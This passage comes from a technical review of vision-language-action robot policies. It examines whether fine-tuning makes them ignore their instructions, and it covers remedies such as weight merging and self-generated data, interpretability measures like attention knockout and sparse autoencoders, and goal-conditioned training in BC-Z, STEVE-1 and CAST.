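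The two policies trained on both colours allow a direct test of the information bound. One was trained with only one cube in view, so the image identified the task and the instruction was redundant. It chose the right cube in 13 of 20 trials, where guessing would give about 10. The other was trained with both cubes in view, so only the instruction identified the task, and it chose correctly every time. The number of demonstrations, the instructions and the cube positions were the same, so the second cube is the most likely cause of the difference. But varying the instruction within a scene isn't always enough, since the password policy in DexJoCo barely responded to its instruction.

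### Did the policy forget how to place objects?

Garg and colleagues also report that fine-tuning on picking-up demonstrations made the policy completely forget how to place objects, with a success rate of 0%. But the success rate was also 0% before fine-tuning, because the robot couldn't grasp anything. The share of trials in which the arm moved to the requested container after trying to grasp the object did fall, from 25% (five trials) to 0%.

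This happened only to the policy trained with both cubes in view. The green-only policy still moved to the right container in 25% of trials, and the policy trained with one cube in view did so in 35%. Even the policy that scored 0% moved towards the basket in half of its trials when asked to put laundry there, compared with 30% before fine-tuning, so it had not lost the movement altogether. Perhaps the words "and place it in" no longer triggered the movement in scenes that resembled the cube demonstrations, which would be a loss of goal use. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so some of this pattern may also be noise.

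A blind comparison gives clearer evidence that a policy can use one part of an instruction and ignore another. Six raters watched videos of a policy trained on human demonstrations of picking up and placing objects. When the instruction was to push an object, the policy went for the right object in 82% of the ratings but attempted a push in only 38%. In 43% it picked the object up instead, so the noun often affected its behaviour when the verb did not. The raters all judged the same 20 scenes, so the effective sample is smaller than 120 ratings. Garg and colleagues don't report how the original π0.5 responded to these requests, so it is unclear how much fine-tuning reduced its ability to follow them.

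### Swapping fruit

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that ignored the noun as well. The policy was a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on 500 demonstrations of each of ten tasks from VLABench, a simulated benchmark. In the Select Fruit task, the instruction names one of the fruits on the table, and the robot has to put it on a plate.

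They first changed only the fruit named in the instruction, for example by requesting the peach instead of the pear. In all 10 episodes, the arm still reached for the original fruit. They then kept the original instruction and swapped the positions of the named fruit and another object. The policy grasped the named fruit in its new position in 3 of 18 episodes.

Neither result alone identifies the shortcut. The first counts against an instruction shortcut like π0's in LIBERO-Object, because the word "peach" should have sent the arm somewhere else, but it also fits a policy that recognised pears and preferred them whatever the request. The second counts against that policy, which would have followed the pear to its new position. The explanation that fits both results is that the policy chose a place from the overall layout, regardless of the name in the instruction or the fruit in that place.

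The second result is less certain than the first. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured it with a progress score that rises only when the robot grasps the named fruit, so a failed grasp of the right fruit scores the same as a reach to the wrong place. They state that the arm went to the old location in the other 15 episodes, but they also call 3 of 18 a lower bound on how often the policy followed the instruction. Both samples are also small. A result of 10 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate as low as 69%, and 3 out of 18 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 41%.

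The swaps also tested the policy only after fine-tuning, so they don't establish that it lost any ability. A fair test of the original π0.5 would need to record where the arm reached, because success rates would probably be uninformative. Garg and colleagues found that the released π0.5 completed none of the tasks in RoboTwin, another simulator. The training data was not especially narrow, with 5,000 demonstrations of ten tasks. The policy could still memorise layouts because training on varied tasks does not make the fruit's name necessary within the fruit task.

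### Forgetting during longer training

Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, tracked the decline during training. They trained π0 on 117 LIBERO tasks and then fine-tuned it separately on each of three new tasks, with about 45 demonstrations per task. To measure forgetting, they tested the policy on 20 of the earlier tasks, with ten episodes of each. Success on these tasks fell as fine-tuning continued, and with enough training the policy also got worse at the new task. A lower learning rate slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and it made the policy worse at the new task when the objects or the background changed.

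Garg and colleagues found a similar decline in RoboTwin. After training on ten simulated tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 90.8% of episodes. They then fine-tuned it on 100 demonstrations of stacking a red and a green block in either order. Success on the ten earlier tasks fell to 16.6%, and the policy failed every episode on six of them. With 50 episodes per task, the drop is too large to be due to chance.

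However, these success rates don't show whether a policy has stopped using its goal or become less skilled. A policy asked to open a microwave fails whether it looks for blocks to stack or reaches for the microwave and misses the handle. In addition, ten of the LIBERO test's 20 tasks come from LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object, where a policy could keep succeeding after it stopped using language.

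### Averaging the weights

The remedy of Yadav and colleagues is to average the network's weights from before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α)θ_pre + αθ_ft.

Here θ_pre are the weights before fine-tuning, θ_ft are the weights after it, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Setting α = 0 gives the original policy, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. The merged network is no larger or slower than either.

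It isn't obvious that averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning should help. In a linear policy, this averages the outputs. Suppose fine-tuning corrects the action for the new task from 3 to 5 but shifts the action for an old task from the correct value of −3 to −1. With α = 0.5, the merged policy outputs 4 and −2, which are both wrong.

In deep networks, merging did better than this compromise. Yadav and colleagues fine-tuned π0-FAST-DROID, a VLA for a single arm, on about 50 demonstrations of wiping a whiteboard and, separately, about 100 of putting a plate in a rack. They ran ten trials per scene and gave partial credit for completed steps. The ordinary fine-tuning methods scored 70–80% in the scene used for the demonstrations, but their average fell to 30–50% when the objects, background or camera changed. The merged policies scored above 60% with the plate and close to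 80% with the whiteboard in these changed scenes.

The merged policies also did as well as the original policy on its earlier tasks. This test had 44 trials covering 17 instructions, and some of its scenes didn't determine the task. On one table, the robot had to put either a watermelon or a roll of tape in a purple bowl, depending on the trial. Good scores in such scenes suggest that the merged policies still used their instructions. But the scoring rewarded finished steps and didn't count reaches for the wrong object, and each of these requests had only two trials.

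Yadav and colleagues say they don't fully understand why averaging works. They cite earlier research suggesting that networks fine-tuned from the same starting point lie in a connected region of low error. Training tends to stop near the edge of that region, while the average falls closer to its centre.

The choice of α matters because a policy too close to the original one almost never completes the new task. The values chosen by testing on a separate scene were 0.5 or 0.75 on the real robot and 0.7 to 0.9 in LIBERO. In LIBERO, averaging only the weights of the language model worked about as well as averaging all of them. This comparison changed the scene and kept the instruction fixed, so it does not show whether merging repairs the policy's use of language. Giving the policy a counterfactual instruction before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning and after merging would test this.

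### Training on the policy's own attempts

Garg and colleagues generate extra training data by running the original policy on the new robot with requests such as putting a spoon in a blue bowl, and recording each observation and the policy's action. They discard attempts that never approach the requested object or look unsafe. They then fine-tune on an equal mix of human demonstrations and these recordings. Some recordings start from the same scene with different instructions, so that the image alone doesn't identify the task.

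The cube experiment used 15 such recordings, none of which contained a successful grasp, but 94% of the grasp attempts and 89% of the placing attempts were aimed at the requested object or container. The recordings therefore showed the policy where to go for each request, while the human demonstrations showed it how to grasp. The table compares the resulting policy with the one trained only on human demonstrations with both cubes in view. Each figure is based on 20 trials.

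| Test | Human demonstrations only | With the policy's own attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained cubes: picked up the right one | 65% | 90% |
| New objects or scenes: went for the right object | 50% | 55% |
| Pick-and-place: went for the right object | 75% | 90% |
| Pick-and-place: moved to the right container | 0% | 90% |
| Pick-and-place: completed the task | 0% | 55% |

The evidence that the remedy restored placing is stronger than the evidence that it restored the choice of object. The gains in moving to the right container and completing the task are too large to be chance, but the rise from 75% to 90% in going for the right object could be chance. The recordings consisted of pick-and-place attempts, so the policy improved on a kind of task that the extra data covered. When the request was only to pick up a new object, the policy chose correctly in one more trial than before and remained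 below the 70% of the original π0.5.

However, adding the policy's own attempts instead of human pick-and-place demonstrations did help with pushing, a kind of task outside the training data. In the blind comparison, it raised the share of ratings with an attempted push from 38% to 82%. Both policies went for the right object about equally often. In RoboTwin, ten recordings of each earlier task raised success on those tasks from 16.6% to 70.6%.

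In one case in the same paper, narrow fine-tuning appears to have improved goal-following, and the remedy undid much of the improvement. Garg and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 60 demonstrations of fitting coloured gears onto a toy caterpillar, with two or three different instructions for each scene. When then given the ordinary pick-and-place requests, the policy went for the right object in 90% of 20 trials and moved to the right container in 85%, compared with 70% and 25% before fine-tuning. The remedy, adding the policy's own attempts, lowered these figures to 80% and 35%, and the policy picked the object up in only 20% of trials, down from 85%. Garg and colleagues suggest that it had learned from failed grasps of ordinary objects, while its only successful examples involved the larger gears.

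The gear demonstrations may have helped because they required the policy to read a colour and carry the gear to a named target. They were narrow in subject but, unlike the green-cube demonstrations, could not be fitted well without the instruction.

### Developers' figures after specialisation

Developers often report that their models follow instructions well after fine-tuning. In *GigaBrain-0.7*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested their own VLA and several others on six tasks that required the robot to pick out a target by its colour, identity or position. A trial counted as a success only if the robot handled the right target. On PiPER, a two-armed robot, GigaBrain-0.7 averaged 91.5% and π0.5 88.8%. On the company's own humanoid, Maker H01, they averaged 84.2% and 75.2%.

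The PiPER difference could easily be due to chance, since each configuration typically had only 10 to 20 trials. But both models did well on PiPER, which counts against a general claim that fine-tuning destroys instruction following. The result fits better with the cube experiment, where the policy trained with both cubes in view also chose correctly between those cubes every time but had more trouble with new objects. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned each model on demonstrations of the tasks in the test, so their figures mainly show that a specialised policy can distinguish between alternatives it was trained on.

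The figures also depend on both goal use and skill. In one Maker H01 task, the instruction identified the wooden block to take by its position relative to a plate. Two competing models scored 0%. If the requests were balanced between left and right, a skilled policy that ignored the instruction would have succeeded about half the time, so these models probably couldn't do the movement. Ye and colleagues give no scores for the same tasks before fine-tuning, so their results don't show how much goal use a policy kept.

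Developers also make a claim about an earlier stage, when a vision-language model (VLM) is turned into a vision-language-action model (VLA). Xu and colleagues argued that gradients from an untrained action expert may damage the VLM. Knowledge insulation blocks those gradients from reaching the VLM. The VLM still learns about movement by predicting actions coded as tokens, while the action expert learns continuous actions by flow matching.

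*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), from Physical Intelligence, reports that this block improved language following over π0 in a table-clearing task where the robot could sensibly grasp many different objects. Training on image-and-text data alongside the robot data also produced good language following without the block. The block is therefore one way to protect language use, but it may not be needed if the VLM is still trained on its original tasks.

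Other developers have adopted the idea. GigaBrain-0.7 weakens the gradients instead of blocking them completely. *LabVLA* (2026), a VLA for scientific laboratories, blocks them during post-training, on the grounds that flow-matching gradients degrade language following and recognition of rare instruments.

Results from Garg and colleagues give reason to doubt that knowledge insulation helps a policy whose action expert is already trained. When they trained π0.5 on the ten RoboTwin tasks, it succeeded in 40.7% of episodes with knowledge insulation and 90.8% without. They suggest that the method is better suited to an action expert that starts from scratch. Freezing the whole VLM, including the image encoder, didn't prevent most of the later forgetting either. After fine-tuning on the block-stacking tasks, success on the earlier tasks fell from 90.8% to 28.8% with the VLM frozen and to 16.6%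 with nothing frozen, so the action expert can evidently forget on its own. Freezing also reduced success on stacking from 93% to 38%. However, a frozen VLM may have preserved some goal use that these success rates don't show.

### How common is the loss?

We can't estimate from these experiments what share of fine-tuned policies stop following their goals. Researchers who propose a remedy for forgetting look for settings where forgetting occurs, and developers who present a new model have reason to choose tasks that the model does well. The two kinds of paper could therefore report opposite results even if all their measurements were correct.

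More trials of the same policy would not show how common forgetting is among fine-tuned policies. Ten out of ten episodes with the wrong fruit are strong evidence about one set of weights, but they count as only one case when estimating that frequency. The forgetting cases also all involve π0, π0.5 or a close relative, and these models may share a weakness that other VLAs lack. Two training runs on the same 30 demonstrations could also produce policies that respond differently to an unfamiliar request.

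Estimating how often fine-tuning reduces goal use would require a sample of fine-tuned policies from ordinary use, chosen without knowledge of how they behave, and testing each one with the same counterfactual requests before and after fine-tuning. The sample would have to be fairly large, because even if five randomly chosen policies had all lost some of their goal use, the true share could still be as low as 48%.

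## Measurements inside the network

When a policy gets a new request but still performs the scene's old task, there are at least two possible explanations. The request may not have reached the part of the network that computes the actions, or it may have reached that part but influenced it less than the image did. Behavioural tests can't distinguish these cases, so several groups have measured or altered the network's internal computations.

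### Attention knockout

Most VLAs are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as image patches and pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each token that every layer updates. It has further tokens for the actions it is about to output. Information passes between tokens through attention. In each layer, token i receives a weighted sum of vectors computed from the other tokens,

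output(i) = Σⱼ w(i, j) v(j),

where the weights w are positive and sum to 1. Token i is said to attend to token j when w(i, j) is large.

Attention knockout sets some of these weights to zero. The experimenter chooses a source, such as the instruction tokens, and a destination, such as the action tokens, then adds a huge negative number to the raw score of every link from source to destination before the network converts the scores to weights. If an action token's weights were 0.5 on the instruction, 0.3 on the image and 0.2 on other action tokens, they become 0, 0.6 and 0.4. The experimenter then compares the actions, or the success rate, with those from a normal run. Repeating this for the image tokens, and for one layer at a time, shows which links the policy's actions depend on and in which layers.

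### Two routes for the instruction

Shi, Ren and colleagues applied this method to π0.5 and OpenVLA in *VLA-Trace* (2026). In π0.5, the image and instruction tokens first attend to each other, and the action tokens then attend to both, so the instruction can reach the actions directly or through the image tokens. The table gives π0.5's success rate over 200 episodes per suite, with each block applied in all layers.

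| Blocked links in π0.5 | Goal | Spatial | Object | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% | 93.5% |
| Text to actions | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 39.0% |
| Image to actions | 4.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Between image and text | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% | 0% |
| Between image and text, and text to actions | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% | 71.5% |

The LIBERO-Goal results suggest that π0.5 depends on language more than Shi and colleagues conclude. They hold that it relies mainly on a route from image to action, which limits the role of language. But only the instruction identifies the task in LIBERO-Goal, and π0.5 still succeeded in 96.5% of episodes when the researchers stopped its action tokens from attending to any text. When they also blocked the links between image and text, success fell to 10.5%, about what a policy would get by doing the same one of the ten tasks every time. The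 instruction must therefore have reached the actions through the image tokens.

The last row gives the results with both routes cut off. Each figure is within 11 points of π0.5's score with a blank instruction in Fang and colleagues' tests. Like masking, this knockout doesn't show what happens when the instruction conflicts with the scene.

Knockout results can be misleading. On LIBERO-Long, blocking the links between image and text reduced success to zero, but blocking the text-to-action links as well brought it back to 71.5%. The first block must therefore have done more than remove information. Perhaps the action expert failed on text vectors without image information because it had only ever received ones mixed with it.

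OpenVLA places the image before the text, and each token attends only to earlier tokens, so text tokens can pick up image information but not the reverse. Blocking the links from text to actions reduced success to zero in all four suites. This doesn't prove that OpenVLA needs its instruction, because the block also covered the fixed words around it, such as "What action should the robot take". When the links from image to actions were blocked instead, OpenVLA still succeeded in 44.0% of LIBERO-Spatial episodes, compared with 75.5% normally, presumably because the text tokens already held some image information.

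### How representations change in training

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of vectors that networks or layers produce for the same inputs. It is close to 1 if inputs with similar vectors in one set also have similar vectors in the other, and close to 0 if the two sets are unrelated. With the vectors as the rows of X and Y, after subtracting the average of each column, the linear version is

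CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA can show that training changed a representation, but not whether the policy uses that representation to choose its actions.

Shi and colleagues compared each model at three stages: the original VLM, the VLA after pretraining on robot data, and the VLA after fine-tuning. In π0.5, the text vectors changed most. In OpenVLA, the text vectors stayed largely the same, while the image vectors and the average over image and text tokens changed more. The similarity between image and text vectors varied a lot between layers and stages in π0.5. It varied more smoothly in OpenVLA but was often weaker.

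The paper interprets the change in π0.5 as language turning into features for control, but forgetting what words mean could lower CKA just as much. In both models the text tokens also attend to the image, so their vectors don't represent language alone. The comparison also lacks a baseline from random features and uses sentences beginning "A photo of a robot" instead of the prompts the policies normally receive.

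### Hidden objects and edited instructions

Shi and colleagues also painted over parts of the camera images. Replacing the target object with the background colour lowered average success by 76 points for π0.5, 60 for OpenVLA-OFT and 48 for OpenVLA. This shows that the policies need to see the object, but not that the instruction selected it, because a policy that always fetched the same object would fail too.

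In LIBERO-Object, painting over the target lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 99.8% to 57.0%. It lowered the success rate of X-VLA, a VLA with about a billion parameters, only from 98.6% to 94.2%. If the paint hid the object completely, both policies must have reached for a memorised place in the episodes where they succeeded. But the paint may have left a visible patch, and OpenVLA-OFT's success rate was 84.8% with black paint, which marks the object's position more clearly.

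In another test, Shi and colleagues changed the objects named in seven LIBERO-Long instructions. Average success fell from about 81% to 59%, but the effect varied by instruction. Changing "book" to "mug" lowered success from 90% to 30%, while changing "white mug" to "red mug" raised it from 75% to 100%. They treat stable scores as a sign that the policy kept to its original task, which implies that the success check still used that task. If so, a drop shows that the edit interfered with the original task, but not that the robot attempted the new one.

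### A camera angle that competes with the instruction

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, traced a known visual shortcut through the network. Following the design of Xing and colleagues, they trained policies on two LIBERO-Spatial tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, and then tested each instruction with the other task's angle. When the angles differed most, π0 and π0.5 went for the bowl paired with that camera angle in training in 99% and 100% of test episodes. SmolVLA, trained on the same demonstrations, never did, but it completed the requested task only 10% of the time.

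To follow the shortcut inside the network, they defined an action margin. Let h be the average final-layer vector of the action tokens in a crossed case. Let c_task be the average vector for the training pair with the same instruction, and c_cue the average for the training pair with the same camera angle. The margin is

m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖.

If h is 2 units from c_task and 1 unit from c_cue, and c_task and c_cue are 2.5 units apart, then m = 0.4. The margin is positive when h is closer to the camera angle's task and negative when it is closer to the requested task.

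They then blocked the action tokens' attention to one source in one layer at a time and measured how the margin changed. They report this analysis for π0, SmolVLA and SmolVLA-V1, a variant built on an older VLM. In all three, attention to the image moved the action vectors towards the camera angle's task in the early layers. In SmolVLA, attention to the instruction in later layers moved them back towards the requested task. This correction was weak or reversed in the models prone to the shortcut. SmolVLA-V1 took the shortcut in 45% of crossed episodes, but the rate varied widely between training runs. These findings led Gerigk and colleagues to task scrubbing, a training method that discourages policies from inferring the task from the image.

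### Transplanting activations

Blocking links shows what a policy needs. The opposite approach is to record the network's activations (its internal vectors) in one run and insert them into another. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) did this with five VLAs in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*.

In one experiment, they recorded activations from π0.5's VLM while it had the correct instruction, then inserted them into a run with a blank instruction. Success in LIBERO-Goal rose from 6% to 80%. Because the recorded activations would have contained information about the instruction, this result is evidence that the VLM represents the goal and that the action expert uses it. They present it as evidence that visual context dominates, which it supports less well. In a more selective test, they edited the VLM's activations only at the positions of the instruction tokens. This restored the choice of task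 without an instruction in four of the five models (all but OpenVLA-OFT), whereas random edits and edits for the wrong task did not.

In their best-known experiment, Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's activations during one task and inserted them into its action expert while it faced a different scene and instruction. By their measure, the arm followed the recorded task 99.6% of the time, and it completed the requested task in only 2.6% of episodes. They conclude that the policy has memorised movements tied to fixed coordinates.

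This experiment can't show how the policy computes its movements. It overwrote the activations in the last two of the expert's 18 layers with recorded vectors, at every action position and every time step, which replaces nearly everything that determines the output. Even a policy that located every object perfectly would then repeat the recorded movement. The recorded vectors do contain the movement, because inserting random vectors of the same size did not make the arm follow the recorded task.

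The same problem affects their test on a real arm. They moved an object 10–15 cm from where it had been during the recording. With the inserted activations, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. Without them, π0.5 went to the new position, so the policy could find the object itself, at least over a distance this short.

### Sparse autoencoders and memorised sequences

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on another network's activations. As *Llama Scope* (2024) explains, an encoder determines which of many features are active and how strongly, and a decoder reconstructs the original vector from them. Researchers train the autoencoder to favour having few features active at once, hoping that each will correspond to something recognisable, such as closing the gripper. The method can show which patterns occur in the activations, but to show that a feature affects the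 robot, researchers have to switch it off or strengthen it and see whether the robot's behaviour changes.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) found that most features in VLAs matched memorised training sequences, while some represented more general movements or meanings. Steering the features changed the robot's behaviour. They also report that fine-tuning on small datasets increased memorisation, whereas larger datasets or knowledge insulation produced more general features. This fits the behavioural evidence on narrow fine-tuning.

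However, a policy could have many memorised features and still depend heavily on its goal. A lookup policy, for example, uses the sentence to choose between memorised movements. The "memorised" label also depends on how researchers assign it. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) adopts several of Swann and colleagues' statistics, including how many episodes a feature appears in and how long it stays active, and trains a classifier on features that people have checked by hand. It counts features specific to particular episodes or objects as memorised, so a feature for a rarely demonstrated object might get this label even if it helps the policy find that object on request.

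*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) cautions against assuming that the features separate cleanly. Grant and colleagues found that switching off a single feature had no effect in 28–92% of the concept–task pairs they tested, depending on the model. The policy may still use the concept in these cases, because other features could carry the same information.

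### High attention without control

Attention weights are easy to read off, but a large weight on the instruction does not show that the instruction determines the action. Suppose an action token puts 0.9 of its attention on the instruction and 0.1 on the image, and its output is the weighted sum of their values. A positive output sends the arm left to a mug, and a negative one sends it right to a bowl. The instruction's value is +0.2 for "mug" and −0.2 for "bowl". The image's value is +5, because the robot always fetched the mug in this scene during training. The output is then 0.68 for "mug" and 0.32 for "bowl", so the arm goes to the mug under either instruction.

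- Request for the mug: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.68.
- Request for the bowl: 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 5 = 0.32.

The arm goes left both times. The instruction gets nine times as much attention as the image, but the image determines the object because its vector is much larger than the instruction's. Attention can also be misleading because a text token may carry information from the image, as in OpenVLA. Conversely, the instruction determined π0.5's task in LIBERO-Goal even though the action tokens could not attend to it.

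Gerigk and colleagues penalised attention from the action tokens to the image during training. This raised a measure they call language share above 90% in every model they evaluated. SmolVLA did well with the penalty, but π0 still took the camera shortcut in 68% of crossed episodes and π0.5 in 79%.

### Do internal measures predict behaviour?

The action margin has the best evidence so far. Across 21 combinations of model and camera difference, Gerigk and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between the margin and the rate of shortcuts, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They computed the margin from first frames alone, without running the robot. They gave the network a familiar image with the other task's instruction and checked which task its action vectors resembled. The margin probably works because this is itself a counterfactual test.

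The attention penalty raises a doubt about how far such measures generalise. Gerigk and colleagues define language share by comparing how far changing the instruction and changing the camera view each move the action vectors along the line between the two tasks. By that definition, a share above 90% means that the first-frame vectors were on average on the requested task's side, so the action margin should also have favoured the instruction. Yet π0 and π0.5 mostly went to the wrong bowl. The image may have had more influence than the instruction after the first frame. Gerigk and colleagues also describe this figure as an attention ratio, so they may have measured something slightly different.

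Measures that only detect whether the instruction is present are worse at showing whether the policy uses it. Grant and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to recognise the type of prompt a model had received, such as correct, blank or negated. The probe was right over 99% of the time in every vision-language-action model. But when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials.

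A diagnosis for one visual cue may not apply to another. The camera angle did not mislead SmolVLA in tests by Gerigk and colleagues, but when Zhang and colleagues requested a different object in LIBERO-Object scenes, the policy went to the scene's usual target location. The two groups used different fine-tuned versions, which could explain some of the difference. A stricter test would compute the action margin for released policies on a benchmark such as LIBERO-CF and use it to predict which requests each policy will follow before running the robot.

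## Multi-task pretraining and varied instructions

Developers often respond to a policy that ignores its goal by training it on more tasks or more varied instructions. Whether this helps depends on what kind of variety they add. Suppose every demonstration in a kitchen moves the mug to the tray and has the same instruction. A developer could add nine other tasks in nine other kitchens, nine other tasks in the same kitchen, or nine other wordings of the mug instruction. All three datasets contain ten equally common instructions. In the table, each demonstrated movement counts as a single action, and different tasks are assumed to need different movements.

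| Dataset | Uncertainty about the instruction, given the scene | Information the instruction adds about the action |
|---|---|---|
| Ten kitchens, one task in each | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| One kitchen, ten tasks | 3.3 bits | 3.3 bits |
| One kitchen, one task in ten wordings | 3.3 bits | 0 bits |

Extra tasks penalise a policy for ignoring the goal only if they share a kitchen. With k equally common tasks in a scene, ignoring the goal raises the loss by log₂ k bits per episode and, as Hou and Zhao point out, limits the success rate to 1/k.

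A policy can learn new movements from tasks set in separate kitchens, but it can still tell which task to do from the kitchen it sees. This may be why an unconditioned policy trained on 24 RoboCasa tasks did nearly as well as a conditioned one in Lian and colleagues' experiments.

Extra wordings make the sentence harder to predict from the scene, but all ten lead to the same movement. They can teach a policy that different sentences mean the same thing, which would help with the paraphrases in LIBERO-Para. But in a kitchen with only one task, the policy can also fit the training data by ignoring every word. Rewording is more useful where the scene also has several tasks, because the policy then has to distinguish changes in wording that change the task from those that don't.

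Including several tasks in one scene doesn't guarantee a grounded policy. If the objects never move, the policy can use the instruction to select a memorised movement, so the demonstrations also need varied object layouts.

### BC-Z: a hundred tasks on crowded tables

In *BC-Z*, Jang, Irpan and colleagues (2022) tested whether a policy trained on many tasks could carry out new ones. They collected 25,877 demonstrations of 100 tasks on 12 robots. Each robot faced a table with 6 to 15 household objects in random positions, so the first image was usually compatible with several tasks, and a memorised location helped little.

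The policy then received sentences for 29 tasks it had never trained on. Most of these tasks combined objects from two sets that had never appeared together in training, such as grapes and a ceramic bowl. With four or five distractors on the table, the policy succeeded in 32% of trials on average. The 44% reported in the abstract covers only the 24 tasks on which the policy succeeded at least once.

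These results are good evidence that the policy used its goal. Jang and colleagues observed that the policy usually moved towards the correct objects and most often failed in the last centimetre, for example by not closing the gripper. Success was 38% with one distractor, only slightly higher than with four or five. A policy that chose objects at random would have lost about half or more of its successes with the extra distractors.

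On training tasks, the policy succeeded 40% of the time with sentences and 42% with arbitrary task numbers. Liu and colleagues also found on LIBERO that language had no advantage over task IDs. The held-out tasks are more informative, because an arbitrary number for a new task would have given the policy no information about it.

BC-Z could also take its goal from a video of a person doing the task. When Jang and colleagues trained the video encoder only through the imitation loss, it tended to overfit to the objects in the opening scene and generalised poorly. A goal that contains a picture of a scene can evidently allow another shortcut. The researchers added a loss that pulled the vector for each video towards the vector for the corresponding sentence, but success on held-out tasks was still only 4% with videos.

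BC-Z doesn't show how much of its policy's goal use came from the number of training tasks. On one training task, putting a bottle in a ceramic bowl, the multi-task policy succeeded 52% of the time and a single-task policy 5%. But the multi-task policy was trained on all 25,877 demonstrations and the single-task policy on 1,000. The test also measured skill at a single task, which a policy can have without using its goal input.

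Later projects mainly increased the scale. *Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa* (Moskalenko, Pugacheva et al., 2026) describes the progression from RT-1, which maps images and a task description to actions, through RT-2, which represents actions as text tokens, to OpenVLA, which learned from 970,000 real demonstrations. *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (Kuramshin, Aslan et al., 2026) argues that BC-Z and RT-1 had many demonstrations but too few tasks and scenes. Newer collections such as BridgeData V2 cover more of both. But if each new scene comes with its own task, a policy can still infer the task from the scene and doesn't need the instruction.

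### VPT and STEVE-1: adding a goal after pretraining

In the video game Minecraft, researchers took the opposite route and first trained a policy without any goal. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) used online videos of people playing, which did not record the keys the players pressed. To fill in the missing actions, they used a small set of labelled recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers the player's action from the video. They labelled 70,000 hours of video with this model and trained the VPT policy to imitate the labelled actions.

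VPT is an unconditioned policy with a wide range of skills. *STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) reports that when Baker and colleagues later gave it text instructions, it tended to ignore them and continue its usual behaviour. Its pretraining had covered a great variety of behaviour but had not connected that behaviour to a goal.

To make that connection, Lifshitz and colleagues fine-tuned VPT with hindsight relabelling on 54 million frames of play. They picked random moments in each recording and used the 16 frames ending at each moment as the goal for the stretch before it, so the goal changed several times within one recording. They converted each goal clip into a vector with MineCLIP, a model that gives matching video clips and text similar vectors. They also trained a second network to turn written instructions into the same kind of vector, starting from only 2,000 hand-labelled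 examples.

Relabelling never changes the recorded action, so the necessary variety had to come from how people played. Players in similar forests sometimes chop wood, dig or walk on. The clip of what happened next helps predict which one the player was about to do.

With suitable text instructions, STEVE-1 collected 75 times as much dirt as an unconditioned VPT agent, 22 times as many seeds and 4.9 times as much wood. These ratios partly reflect how rarely VPT collects each item unprompted. Changing the instruction tests goal use more directly, and the table shows how much dirt STEVE-1 collected under different instructions.

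| Instruction | Dirt collected (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| "break a flower" | 0.7 (−0.2 to 1.6) |
| "collect seeds" | 2.7 (0.9 to 4.5) |
| "get dirt" | 9.2 (5.7 to 12.7) |
| A longer prompt that asks for dirt in several ways | 26.7 (19.9 to 33.5) |

STEVE-1 clearly responded to its goal. It also responded strongly to the wording, since the longer prompt for the same task nearly tripled the amount of dirt it collected.

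Lifshitz and colleagues also used MineCLIP to measure how closely episodes matched each of 11 goals. For nine of them, the match was closest when the policy had been given that goal. The exceptions involved similar activities, such as swimming and going underwater. The counts of collected items are stronger evidence, because MineCLIP was used both to produce the goals and to score the episodes.

When Lifshitz and colleagues trained the same network on the relabelled data from random weights, it could collect dirt fairly well but couldn't find and chop down trees. VPT pretraining therefore seems to have supplied such skills, while relabelling gave the user some control over them.

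Relabelling was not enough, because the fine-tuned policy still often ignored its instruction. Lifshitz and colleagues therefore added guidance at run time, which amplifies the goal's effect on the output (see the next section). Guidance increased wood collection 15-fold, more than STEVE-1's overall 4.9-fold advantage over unconditioned VPT. Without guidance, the relabelled policy may therefore have collected no more wood than VPT, although the two comparisons may have used different kinds of goal.

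Later Minecraft agents have built on STEVE-1. For *Optimus-2*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran existing agents with clear instructions and kept only the episodes that succeeded within a reasonable time. This produced 25,000 videos of eight basic tasks. The instruction came before the behaviour, and the success check removed episodes in which the agent did something else. However, the dataset can contain only tasks that an existing agent can already do.

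The Optimus-2 policy earned average rewards of 15.0 for wood and 26.7 for dirt, compared with 11.0 and 10.0 for STEVE-1. It also used a larger language model and a different encoder, so the gain can't be credited to the data alone. In the same comparison, the text-conditioned VPT earned 9.2 for dirt, almost as much as STEVE-1. Lifshitz and colleagues had reported a 3.3-fold advantage for STEVE-1 over that policy, but the advantage probably depended on the longer prompt.

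### CAST: new instructions with new actions

Robot researchers can rarely collect as much varied behaviour as Minecraft players produce. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds alternative behaviours to existing recordings. Suppose a recording shows a robot turning right into a hallway. A VLM is given the image from just before the turn and suggests something else the robot could have done, such as turning left towards a door. It writes both a full instruction and a simple command, "turn left". A separate policy that follows only simple commands then produces the actions for a left turn from that image.

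The same image now has two instructions and two different actions. Ordinary relabelling, by contrast, would have produced another description of the right turn.

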